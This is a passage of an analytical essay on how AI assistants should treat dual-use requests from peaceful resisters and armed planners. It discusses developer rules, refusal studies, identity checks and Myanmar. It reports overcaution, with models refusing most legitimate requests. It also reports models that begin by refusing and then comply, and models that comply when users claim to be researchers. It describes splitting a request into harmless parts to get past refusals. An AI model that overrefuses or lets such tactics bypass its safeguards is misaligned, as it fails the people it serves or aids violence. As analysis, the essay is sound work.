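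Anthropic also considers harm that Claude causes directly generally worse than harm that someone else causes with its help. Askell and colleagues compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches lockpicking to a student who then breaks in. The decision rule doesn't make this distinction, because a victim's death counts the same either way. Advice on the five skills is nearly always like the lockpicking class, so this principle should make Claude somewhat more willing to give it. An assistant that carries out tasks itself, such as compiling a file on a guard's movements, is closer to the locksmith who breaks in.

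Claude isn't supposed to treat a refusal as automatically safe, because refusing also has downsides. The values it should weigh include political freedom as well as the rule of law and "legitimate authority", which Askell and colleagues list in no particular order. These values usually fit together in a democracy, but they would have conflicted in Poland in 1982, when the government had banned Solidarity. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules and accept that this makes Claude less predictable. An organiser in a dictatorship therefore can't be sure in advance whether Claude will help her.

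### OpenAI's prohibitions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on fixed rules. The rules and examples discussed here come from the October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that mostly concerned teenagers and the limits of what models can do. A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the document around five values, including minimising harm and respecting people's ability to make their own choices. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI says these principles were already in the document. The blogger thezvi compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the most basic prohibitions unchanged.

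The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules requires a model to refuse to facilitate illicit behaviour, whether by giving instructions or by improving a user's existing plan. The model also may not create anything that praises or aids violent extremism, such as a recruitment pamphlet for the Islamic State, but it can discuss the subject factually and should answer a user who asks what the group is. Neither users nor companies that build products on the models can override these rules.

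The rule on illicit behaviour could keep models from helping civil resistance, because governments decide what is illegal. The Birmingham sit-ins broke the city's segregation laws, and anyone who helped Solidarity's treasurer after 1982 was helping a banned union. A model that applied the rule literally would refuse to help the sit-in organisers or the treasurer. OpenAI probably doesn't want this, since it also promises not to let its models be used for "eroding participation in civic processes". But if two of OpenAI's highest-level rules conflict, a model should default to doing nothing, so an organiser would still get no help.

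According to thezvi, the October 2026 version warns that a model undermines people's freedom if it privately decides "what future society should choose". The warning is sensible and resembles the British judges' reluctance to decide which foreign rebels deserve to win. But a model that avoids choosing sides may still favour the government if it uses that government's laws to judge what is illicit.

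Some of OpenAI's examples come close to the five skills. In one, a user writes that somebody is hanging around outside the house late at night and won't leave, and the model should give immediate steps, starting with calling the emergency services. That is good advice for most people, but much worse for a journalist in a dictatorship if the man outside is a policeman. A model can't easily recognize her situation unless she explains where she is and what she does.

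Another rule could help preserve evidence. A model may translate, summarise or classify material that the user supplies, even if it would refuse to produce the same material itself. A human rights monitor could therefore have a model translate a militia commander's speech for a court. The commander's supporters could ask for the same translation, but OpenAI considers the extra risk minimal because the user already has the text and many other tools can translate it. This argument from uplift seems right for a translation, but sorting 10,000 videos by hand is so slow that a model could make a real difference to either side.

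### Political messages for particular groups

The rule that most directly restricts mass messaging is about influencing the political views of specific demographic groups, not about violence. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user asks for social media posts that will stir anti-government feeling among 18–25-year-olds in Great Britain by emphasising their economic anxieties. The model should decline, but it can offer to write about personal finance instead.

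Mass messaging is probably the skill that most clearly favours unarmed campaigns, so this result is odd if we consider only the risk of violence. A campaign that wants students, pensioners and nurses to join the same strike has good reason to write a different leaflet for each group. It may also want to write one for the soldiers who will face the marchers, because defections matter so much to its success. Soldiers might not count as a demographic group, but a cautious model could refuse to write that leaflet too.

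OpenAI reasonably wants to stop people from using its models to manipulate voters. A foreign government trying to stir up trouble in Britain could ask for exactly the posts in the example, and the decision rule doesn't cover this harm. A company can care about both manipulation and violence, but it should not expect a restriction on targeted messages to hinder armed cells much, because they rarely need such messages.

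The restriction probably hinders campaigners only modestly. The same document lets a model write a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at a particular person, and give general arguments for or against a candidate. An organiser could ask for a general appeal and adapt it to each group herself. She would lose some time, but less than if the model refused to discuss politics at all.

Models may also follow such a rule less reliably than others. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against the developers' own written rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed its rules 79% of the time on average but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% against the constitution of the time. In the main comparison, a company's model both wrote the responses and graded them, so a high score could partly come from using the same model for both. Both companies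 have replaced these models, but the result still shows that a written rule describes what a developer wants, and models may not always follow it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges this about the newest version of its guidelines.

### Tests with terrorist requests

The most relevant test of behaviour is a pilot reported in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) by Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that helps companies and governments counter terrorist use of the internet. Graders assessed nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, most of them open-weight, meaning that anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. Some requests stated a harmful purpose, some gave no purpose and some claimed to be for research. The graders also compared the responses with what a person could easily find by searching the web.

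About a third of the responses gave usable uplift by that standard. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began by refusing but then supplied the content, so a test that checked only the opening sentence would have overstated their safety.

The results varied widely by topic. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two thirds of requests about operational security (avoiding discovery), agentic planning (having an AI system work through a plan in several steps) and autonomous operations. They complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content was the same.

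Operational security is the closest of these topics to hiding reconnaissance and detecting surveillance. Models could have a good reason to refuse requests about it less often than requests about explosives. Far more peaceful people want to know whether someone is following them than how to build a bomb, and mistakenly helping with a bomb is likely to do more damage. A lower refusal rate for operational security would therefore be consistent with the decision rule, though not necessarily a gap this large.

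Tech Against Terrorism's explanation is less flattering to developers. It says they trained their models to refuse the most recognisable threats and neglected the rest. Some of its other results support this. Models refused only about a third of requests about improvised chemical weapons, which hardly any peaceful person needs. If developers had weighed who asks and how much harm could follow, models should have refused these requests about as often as those about explosives. The high compliance on operational security may therefore be an oversight too, even if part of it happens to be justified.

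In the pilot, the organisation counted every answer to its requests as a failure, because it based the requests on ways terrorists could misuse AI. This is fair when the user says he wants to hurt people, but less so when the message gives no purpose, because a reporter or a stalking victim might send the same message. The organisation tested models only in English, with single questions, and covered 26 of 151 kinds of misuse. It considers the failures it found a minimum, because a real planner can ask again after a refusal.

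However, these averages may overstate how much help an ordinary user would get, because two of the 27 models had been stripped of their safety training before the test. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, leaving them out could lower the share of responses that gave uplift by up to about five percentage points. The ranking of Claude and the Emirati model Falcon3 as the safest is rough, because each model gave only about 92 responses, or three or four for each kind of misuse.

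In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published a test of ten popular chatbots. Their testers posed as teenagers who seemed to be planning violence and asked about places and weapons. Most of the chatbots usually helped. OpenAI criticised the methods, and Google replied that the testers had used an older model and that its answers added little to publicly available information. Google's point about the value of the answers is serious, since the test measured whether chatbots answered rather than how much the answers would have helped an attacker. Even so, the chatbots should have taken the hints of violence into account.

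### AI in real attacks

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks public cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

Attackers do use these tools, but the count doesn't show how many of those people would be alive if the tools had refused. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He died and seven other people were injured. The police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warnings against illegal activity. Livelsberger had served in the Army's Special Forces, so he may already have known much of what he needed. Nobody can know whether he would have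 found the same information elsewhere or given up without a convenient source.

The tracker may also overstate AI's importance relative to other sources, because police can often recover a suspect's chatbot conversations but rarely learn which library books he read. But AI use is harder to detect when attackers deleted their accounts or ran a model on their own computer. The tracker probably also leaves out planners who gave up after an assistant refused to help.

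Armed planners would be very rare even if the tracker greatly undercounted them. If it missed 99 of every 100 cases and 300 million people used AI assistants, there would be about 3,000 such planners, or one for every 100,000 users. The share among people who ask about hiding reconnaissance would be higher, but we can't estimate it from the tracker, which doesn't count the peaceful people who asked the same things.

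### Refusing people with good reasons

Assistants also refuse requests they should help with. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studied how models respond when a user asks for help breaking a rule that doesn't deserve obedience. In one case, a journalist under authoritarian censorship asked for help getting around it. One model gave her practical advice, and another refused.

They used an AI model to write 1,290 such cases and sent them to 18 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different settings. In some cases the rule came from a body with no right to impose it. In others the rule was unfair or unfairly applied, or the user had a good reason to break an otherwise valid rule. For comparison, the rules in 209 cases were just, and a model should help to enforce them. Another AI model recorded whether each response contained advice the user could act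 on, without being told which configuration had produced it.

The models helped in 24.6% of the cases where the rule didn't deserve obedience, compared with 4.2% of the cases where the rule was just. Within the first group, the rate ranged from 22.7% when the user had a good reason to break a valid rule to 32.9% when the authority was illegitimate. The good reasons included civil disobedience, conscientious objection and 11 other kinds.

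A model could have good reasons to refuse some of these requests. A just cause doesn't make it safe to explain how to disable a lock or forge a document, because the next person who asks may be lying about theirs. Pattison and colleagues therefore used an AI model to mark the cases in which a helpful answer would need dangerous knowledge, such as how to use weapons, commit fraud or breach computer security. In the remaining cases, models still failed to help 59.6% of the time. The paper's figures imply the following rates.

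| Share of requests that models helped with | Just rule | Rule that didn't deserve obedience |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous knowledge needed** | About 7% | About 40% |
| **Dangerous knowledge needed** | About 4% | About 13% |

When the answer involved dual-use knowledge, models' responses depended much less on whether a rule was just. This matters for hiding reconnaissance and detecting surveillance, which a cautious model could easily put in the bottom row. The sorting was imperfect, though, and Pattison and colleagues think it may have marked too many of the cases with undeserving rules as dangerous (57%).

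The top right-hand figure is the most worrying. Users can lie to a model about their government, but lying gains an attacker little if the answer contains nothing dangerous, so refusing six out of ten such people protects hardly anyone.

Pattison and colleagues also found that models often discussed whether a rule deserved obedience and then refused anyway. The AI grader found such a discussion in more than half of the refusals. The true share is probably lower, because two human reviewers found it less often than the grader did. The reviewers and the grader agreed much more closely on whether a response helped, so the main result seems sound.

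OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models were the most restrictive, helping in 8% to 11% of cases where the rule didn't deserve to be followed. xAI's Grok 4 helped in 58% of those cases, but also in 33.5% of the comparison cases, where the rule was just. An organiser might prefer Grok 4, but so would someone with much worse intentions. Gemini and Claude distinguished better between the two kinds of case, though no model often helped break the first kind of rule but rarely the second.

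In this study, a refusal is any response that leaves the user unable to do what she asked, even one that sympathises with her and explains how to file a complaint. That advice may be the best available if the rule comes from a landlord in a country with working courts. But a complaint against a dictator who appoints the judges is useless and may identify her as a troublemaker.

Only 134 of the 1,290 cases concerned a national government, and 24 of those involved a government without legitimate authority. Many of the rest were about employers, schools, housing associations or automated systems. Pattison and colleagues also tried to keep only obvious cases by discarding any in which a reasonable person might defend the rule. Real disputes are often less clear, and models may refuse more often in unclear cases. Someone who rewords a request several times may get more help than the response to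 a single message suggests.

### No direct comparison of the five skills

None of these tests compares how models treat the five skills. The closest figure combines operational security with two other topics, and *Blind Refusal* sorted its cases by the kind of rule rather than by the skill the user needed. Published results barely cover evidence preservation or supply caching.

In one of the two main studies, models gave usable help in about a third of responses to terrorist requests. In the other, they did so in a quarter of the cases where someone faced a rule that didn't deserve obedience. The studies used different models and different definitions of help, and the terrorism pilot included the two models without safety training, so the difference doesn't show that assistants are more likely to help terrorists.

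A test that uses only one kind of asker can't settle the matter either, as the following example shows.

| Share of people helped, in invented numbers | Planners asking about followers | Journalists asking about followers |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 40% | 45% |
| Assistant B | 40% | 95% |

A test with only planners would give these assistants the same score, although Assistant B is far more useful. A fairer test would include requests from both kinds of people for each of the five skills and grade the answers by how much they helped.

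## Which rule an AI assistant could follow

To grade an assistant's answers, a company needs a rule for which answers are right, and that rule has to work on a message from a stranger. The rule could depend on how much more the skill helps armed groups than unarmed ones, either alone or together with the level of detail the user wants. It could instead depend on whether the request is linked to a specific target or operation, the purpose the user states, the user's verified identity, or the legitimacy of the government the user is resisting.

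Six requests show how these rules differ:

- **Court video:** a witness wants to store a video of police violence so that a court will accept it.
- **Strike call:** a union wants to write a public call for a strike.
- **Parked car:** a human rights defender is worried about a car outside her home.
- **Barracks:** a man wants to know that nobody is following him on his way to a barracks, which he names.
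- **Food and paper:** a strike committee wants to protect its food and printing paper from raids.
- **Police station:** someone wants to visit a police station repeatedly without being noticed.

In the table, "part" means that the assistant gives general or protective advice and leaves out the rest.

| Rule | Court video | Strike call | Parked car | Barracks | Food and paper | Police station |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
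| Lean | Help | Help | Part | Part | Part | Decline |
| Lean and detail | Help | Help | Help | Part | Part | Decline |
| Link to a target or operation | Help | Help | Help | Decline | Help | Decline |
| Stated purpose | Help | Help | Help | Part | Help | Part |
| Verified identity, if the user has no credentials | Help | Help | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Legitimacy, if the assistant rejects the government | Help | Help | Help | Help | Help | Help |
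| Legitimacy, if the assistant accepts the government | Help | Help | Help | Decline | Decline | Decline |

Every rule leads to the same response to the court video and the strike call, so an assistant hardly needs a rule for those. Most people would probably also want it to help the defender and the strike committee, and to be careful about the barracks and the police station. Two rules produce those results. An assistant following the rule about targets would decline both worrying requests, and one following the rule about stated purpose would help with them in part. But these six requests make both rules look more reliable than they are, because a careful planner would leave out the place and invent a harmless purpose.

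### Judging the question

A rule based only on how far a skill leans toward armed groups treats everyone who asks about that skill alike. If the defender and the man planning to attack the barracks both ask about surveillance detection, both get a partial answer. She may urgently need the rest, and he may already have enough to carry out the attack. The worked example with organisers and planners also showed that an assistant has to consider the size of each group and of the possible harm.

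A rule that also considers how detailed the advice is would help the defender, because general advice covers most of what she needs, such as whom to tell and what to write down. Such advice rarely lets a planner do something new. The people this rule fails are mostly those who need practical detail for peaceful reasons. For example, a strike committee in a dictatorship would get advice on keeping paper dry but not on hiding it from the police. A committee with experienced friends can ask them instead, so the rule most hurts the people who are most isolated.

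The rule about targets should count only a place, person or operation that the user wants to approach or act against without the other side knowing. A cruder rule would also cover a strike call, which names an employer and a date, and the court video, which shows a particular police operation. Under the narrower rule, a public strike call would not count because the employer can read it.

Even so, some peaceful people have reasons to visit a barracks or a police station. An organiser may want to talk quietly to soldiers about changing sides, a reporter may be meeting a soldier who saw a massacre, and a man may be trying to learn whether the police are still holding his brother. An assistant following the rule about targets would refuse to help them because they were honest about where they were going. It would also give a general answer to someone planning an attack if he didn't mention his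 destination, and his victims would suffer for that mistake.

### Judging the person

People rarely pretend to be planning violence, so an assistant can take a stated violent purpose seriously, allowing for fiction and jokes. A peaceful purpose is much weaker evidence because anyone can make one up. Suppose 60% of people planning violence invent a peaceful purpose, while only 30% of honest users give their real one. A peaceful explanation would then double the odds that the user was planning violence. Models in the terrorism pilot nevertheless complied far more often when users claimed to be researchers. Relying on stated purposes harms the victims of good liars, as well as honest people who explain nothing or whose explanation sounds illegal, such as hiding leaflets from the police.

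Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, starts from the same weakness, which is that safety systems usually infer a request's context from the request itself, which the user wrote. He proposes relying instead on facts about the user that are harder to fake. A company would define risk categories in advance and publish the credentials each one requires. As the model writes an answer, a classifier would check whether it falls into one of these categories. If it does, the system would stop the answer unless the user had the required credentials. Harmless answers would need no credentials, and the model would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

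His suggested first version would require credentials only for advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity. Users would need an institutional email address, and an authorised representative would have to confirm that they belonged to the institution. None of the six requests falls into those categories, so an assistant following this version would answer them all without asking users who they were. The table assumes that a company has added a category for avoiding observation and searches.

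Wybitul suggested confining each kind of risky knowledge to a small module inside an AI model, so that the system could detect when the model used it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that a related method, GRAM, kept knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp separate in an 800-million-parameter model, which is small by current standards. Surveillance detection would probably be harder to isolate than virology, because it appears in spy novels and advice for stalking victims as well as in specialist manuals.

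The harder problem is that not everyone can produce credentials. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends giving cyber defenders different access to AI from other users, and Linder and colleagues also suggest more permissive tiers for verified professionals. These proposals suit a hospital's security team, which has an employer, an official email address and no reason to hide. People hiding from a government may have no employer or official email address to show.

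A banned union can't confirm anyone's membership without exposing its members and itself. A request to confirm a striking state teacher's job would go to the ministry she is striking against. Exiles may lack valid papers. Vrieze (2024), in *Resisting the Return of Military Rule*, interviewed members of Myanmar's resistance and found that many of those in Thailand preferred to stay indoors because their legal status was so tenuous. Asking interviewees to introduce him to others hardly worked, because people took great care not to expose each other.

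Identity checks also leave records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes strict checks meant to control who can rent enough computing power to train advanced AI. Providers would log each customer's use under a verified identity and compare names with international watchlists. If an AI assistant worked this way, a government could demand or steal the log and see which citizens had asked about avoiding the police. A government that calls its critics terrorists might also get their names onto a watchlist.

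Wybitul acknowledges problems with privacy and unequal access, and would have outside bodies do the checking. An organisation such as Front Line Defenders could perhaps vouch for a defender without giving the AI company her name. This might work well for people the organisation knows, but a farmer who has never heard of it would still get nothing.

People with genuine credentials can also intend harm. Matthew Livelsberger, who blew up the Cybertruck in Las Vegas, was a serving soldier and could have proved it. A policeman who wants to follow a journalist would pass almost any check. Verification therefore seems more useful as a condition for specialist help than for basic safety advice, where it would mostly burden the people with the best reasons to stay anonymous.

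### Judging the government

Under the last rule, the assistant decides whether to help based on whom the user is resisting. In a dictatorship, it would help all six people, including the man on his way to the barracks. But a bad government doesn't make every attack on it acceptable, and the people harmed by this mistake would include conscripts, cleaners and passers-by. If the assistant wrongly accepts a government as legitimate, the strike committee gets no help.

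Myanmar shows how hard the judgement can be. In November 2020, the National League for Democracy won 396 of the 476 contested seats in the national parliament. The army seized power on 1 February 2021. Ousted lawmakers and their allies formed a National Unity Government (NUG), which some Western governments have partly recognised. The army later held its own elections, which ended in January 2026. Mathieson (2026), in *No Letup in Myanmar's Brutal Civil War*, reports that voting took place only in areas the military controlled and that only parties approved by the army took part. A military-backed government took office that April.

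An assistant that recognises whoever holds office as the legitimate government would side with Myanmar's generals. One that relies on the last free election would side with the National Unity Government (NUG), though several ethnic armed organisations that hold territory never joined it. Any government the assistant rejected would also put pressure on the company behind it.

Facts about a government still help an assistant choose its advice, such as whether the defender should call the police about the car outside her home. The assistant can use these facts without deciding who ought to rule the country.

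### When a movement takes up arms

Five of the six rules are meant in some way to separate peaceful resisters from violent ones, but in a real movement the two groups may be the same people. Myanmar's resistance began with strikes by health workers and teachers. BBC's *Myanmar* reports that Moe Sandar Myint organised the first of many workers' protests four days after the coup, and that the rallies of the first month resembled carnivals.

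Soldiers then began shooting protesters. On 26 March 2021, residents of the town of Tamu defended their protest sites with single-shot hunting rifles. *Between cooperation and competition* (2024), a report by the conflict-data organisation ACLED, records this as the first battle between the army and an armed group organised by civilians. The next day security forces killed at least 158 protesters across the country, including seven children. The NUG adopted a strategy of armed revolution in May and declared a "People's Defensive War" in September. By November 2024, ACLED had counted more than 2,600 new armed groups, most of which were founded by former protesters or grew out of groups that protesters had founded.

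Vrieze found that the movement's existing networks made this change possible. Activists used connections they had built for protest to find money, weapons and training. Many resisters never fought, and some striking civil servants set up schools and clinics in areas that armed groups controlled. An assistant that helped a teacher write a strike call in February 2021 might have helped someone who was fighting by June.

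It would still have been right to help her. Knowing how to call a strike is little use in an ambush, and the army's killings did far more than any leaflet to turn protesters into fighters. An assistant should judge what it is asked to do now, since it can't predict what a government's soldiers will do next month. If the same teacher later asks how to approach a barracks unseen, the assistant would judge that as a new request under the rule about targets.

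The change does affect the base rate. Myanmar has about 54 million people, and Vrieze cites an estimate of 65,000 new resistance fighters, or one for every 830 people. The worked example had one planner for every 10,000 organisers and a limit on lean of 10. With one fighter for every 830 people, the limit falls to about 0.8 if nothing else changes, so the assistant should decline to help even with some skills that unarmed people want slightly more than armed people do. But good advice can also save lives in a war, which raises the benefit of helping and therefore raises the limit. A company that used such a rule would have to revise it country by country as wars began and ended. The rule about targets needs less revision because it depends less on how many fighters there are.

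A campaigner might object that a movement with armed and unarmed wings needs both, and that an assistant which helps only the unarmed wing weakens the whole movement. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, tested whether unarmed campaigns benefit from an armed struggle alongside them. An armed group might make the peaceful campaigners look like reasonable partners or protect them from attack. It might also give the government an excuse for repression and frighten people away from the campaign.

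They compared 106 mainly unarmed campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or secede.

| | Campaigns | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| No armed struggle alongside | 58 | 35 (60%) |
| Any armed struggle alongside | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| Armed group that emerged from the campaign itself | 29 | 12 (41%) |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. The third row, which is part of the second, gives slightly stronger evidence that armed groups do harm, but it is still weak by the usual statistical standards and disappears after accounting for other factors. Chenoweth and Schock found a clearer difference in participation. After adjusting for the country's population, campaigns alongside an armed struggle had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for the others.

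Violence may have kept people at home, or campaigns may have turned to violence because so few people came. Chenoweth and Schock admit that they can't separate these explanations with their data and that the sample is too small for much confidence. The data also come from the collection that Crabtree and Holbein criticised. In case studies, armed groups seem to have hurt the failed 1988 uprising in Burma (now Myanmar), but they had both good and bad effects on the successful 1986 campaign in the Philippines.

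Chenoweth (2023) reviewed later research in *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* and concluded that organised armed violence appears to reduce an unarmed movement's chances, while unarmed violence, which would include many riots, has more ambiguous effects. So there is no good evidence that an assistant harms an unarmed campaign by declining to help its armed wing. This is little comfort where soldiers have already driven the unarmed campaign off the streets by shooting protesters, as they largely had in Myanmar by the summer of 2021. The studies compare campaigns with and without armed partners, and don't show what people in that position should have done instead.

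### Splitting a task into harmless questions

A planner who expects a refusal can split the request into parts and ask for each separately. Wybitul gives the example of someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. The model would refuse that request, but it might answer a series of ordinary questions about how antibodies recognise viruses. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an AI-assisted spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a real case in which requests that each contributed little added up to a serious attack.

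The man going to the barracks could do the same. He could ask in one conversation how people notice that someone is following them, and in another which buses go to the town where the barracks is. An assistant following the rule about targets would find no target in the first question and no worrying skill in the second.

Splitting a request into parts probably helps the planner less than it helps the virologist. Much of the difficulty in virology is getting the knowledge, which the parts contain, while more of the difficulty in physical skills is applying general advice to a particular street on a particular day. The militants Kenney studied found that hard to learn without practice. An assistant that declines the combined request therefore gives the planner less help, even if he can still ask for the parts, because he has to combine them himself. This would not stop a patient and competent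 planner.

Wybitul argues that credentials solve this problem, because an unverified user can't get even the individual pieces of advanced virology. That seems plausible for virology, but the pieces of a physical plan are far more ordinary. To stop the man from assembling his plan, a company would have to require identification even for ordinary requests such as bus times.

A company could instead look for suspicious combinations of questions across a user's conversations. Suppose a million innocent people ask about being followed, and 1% of them also ask about a barracks or police station. Suppose 100 planners ask about being followed, and half of them also ask about such a place. The system would flag 10,000 innocent people and 50 planners, or 200 innocent people for each planner. A flag might justify a more cautious answer to the next question, but it would be a terrible reason to report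 someone to the police. The system would also have to link conversations to an account and keep them, which creates the same kind of record that makes identity checks dangerous. And a planner could avoid being flagged by splitting the questions between two companies' assistants.

These drawbacks are much smaller within a single conversation. If the man mentions the barracks and then asks a general question about followers, the assistant can read the two messages together without storing anything new.

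### When armed resistance is justified

The most serious objection is that some armed resisters deserve help. The decision rule counts helping an armed planner as harm, but many people would have been glad to help the French Resistance. In *Terrorism and the right to resist*, Finlay extends just war theory to rebels and sets out when they may claim recognition as legitimate actors.

In *Terrorism and the Right to Resist*, a review of the book of the same name, Moore explains that if people have human rights, they must have a right to resist those who suppress them. Moore adds that killing an attacker in defence of life or limb is fairly easy to justify, but killing for free speech or the vote is much harder, because it seems to value a liberty above a life.

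Finlay replies that oppressive governments usually take away liberties by threatening to hurt only those who speak out. People have no duty to give in to such a threat and may go on speaking, meeting and marching. If the government then uses force against them, it attacks their lives as well as their liberties, and they may defend themselves with arms. Any violence must still be necessary, and its expected gains for human rights must outweigh the harm. A group that fights for political rights also needs signs, such as general strikes, mass demonstrations or polls, that the people it claims to represent approve.

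Myanmar in 2021 comes close to meeting these conditions. People voted, protested and went on strike, and soldiers shot them for continuing. It is harder to say whether armed resistance was proportionate. Mathieson gives an estimate of 90,000 deaths on both sides in the five years after the coup, with more than 3.5 million people displaced. In November 2026 the army was still taking territory and had captured a regional headquarters of the NUG, according to state media claims reported in Business Standard's *Myanmar military captures key resistance headquarters, 10 opposition bases*. Nobody could have known these figures in March 2021, and the army bears much of the responsibility for the deaths and displacement, but the figures show how uncertain the calculation is.

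Suppose a resister in Myanmar asks an assistant for help with an attack, and her cause is just. The assistant would also need to know that she belongs to the group she claims, that her target is legitimate, and that she and her comrades will spare civilians. If it is 80% sure of the cause, 70% sure of the target and 70% sure of the restraint, and the three are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 39%. They may well be correlated, since people with a just cause might also be more careful, but the assistant can't check.

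ACLED's report gives some reason for doubt. Resistance groups have assassinated army-appointed administrators, and they risk detaining civilians they mistake for informers. ACLED had also recorded 306 clashes between resistance groups since the coup, so a fighter who says she is attacking the army might be attacking a rival. But these clashes were less than 1% of the political violence, and they don't show that most resisters lack restraint.

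Finlay offers some support for a general refusal. He thinks that terrorism, in which fighters target civilians, might very occasionally be morally justified but that the law should always ban it, because people who consider using it will judge their own case too kindly. An assistant's rule resembles a law because the assistant has to give the same answer to everyone who sends the same message. Moore finds Finlay's position unsatisfactory, partly because it would punish people who had acted justly. Finlay's ban also covers only terrorism, and he believes that some armed resisters have a right to fight, so extending the ban to all of them goes well beyond his argument.

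The strongest objection to declining is that it treats the two sides unequally. *The Ethics of Insurgency* (2017), a review essay, notes that the weaker side in such wars typically relies on stealth and deception, while the government has aircraft, artillery and fortified bases. The skills an assistant would decline to teach are therefore the ones rebels need most. A government's officers can learn surveillance at a police academy, and they may be able to use the same assistant for what looks like routine work. The assistant can't verify their cause, targets or restraint either, so if uncertainty justifies refusing the resister, it also justifies refusing an officer who wants help finding her.

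This answer also weakens the claim that the assistant can't judge the cause. Election results and mass shootings are matters of public record, so the assistant doesn't have to take the resister's word for them. But public records can't show what she will do with a plan or who will be near her target. The case for declining to help with an attack therefore still holds, mainly because the assistant can't know whom she will harm or whether she will show restraint, but only if it applies the same rule to soldiers and police.

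An assistant that refuses to help with attacks can still explain how to treat a wound, how villagers can shelter from an air raid or what the laws of war forbid, because these answers protect people even if the resister asking has lied about her cause. Many of Myanmar's new fighters got weapons training from ethnic armed organisations with decades of experience, so an assistant's refusal to help with an attack probably made little difference to them. A refusal would matter more to a resister with no such allies, and if her cause was just, she would have a fair complaint.
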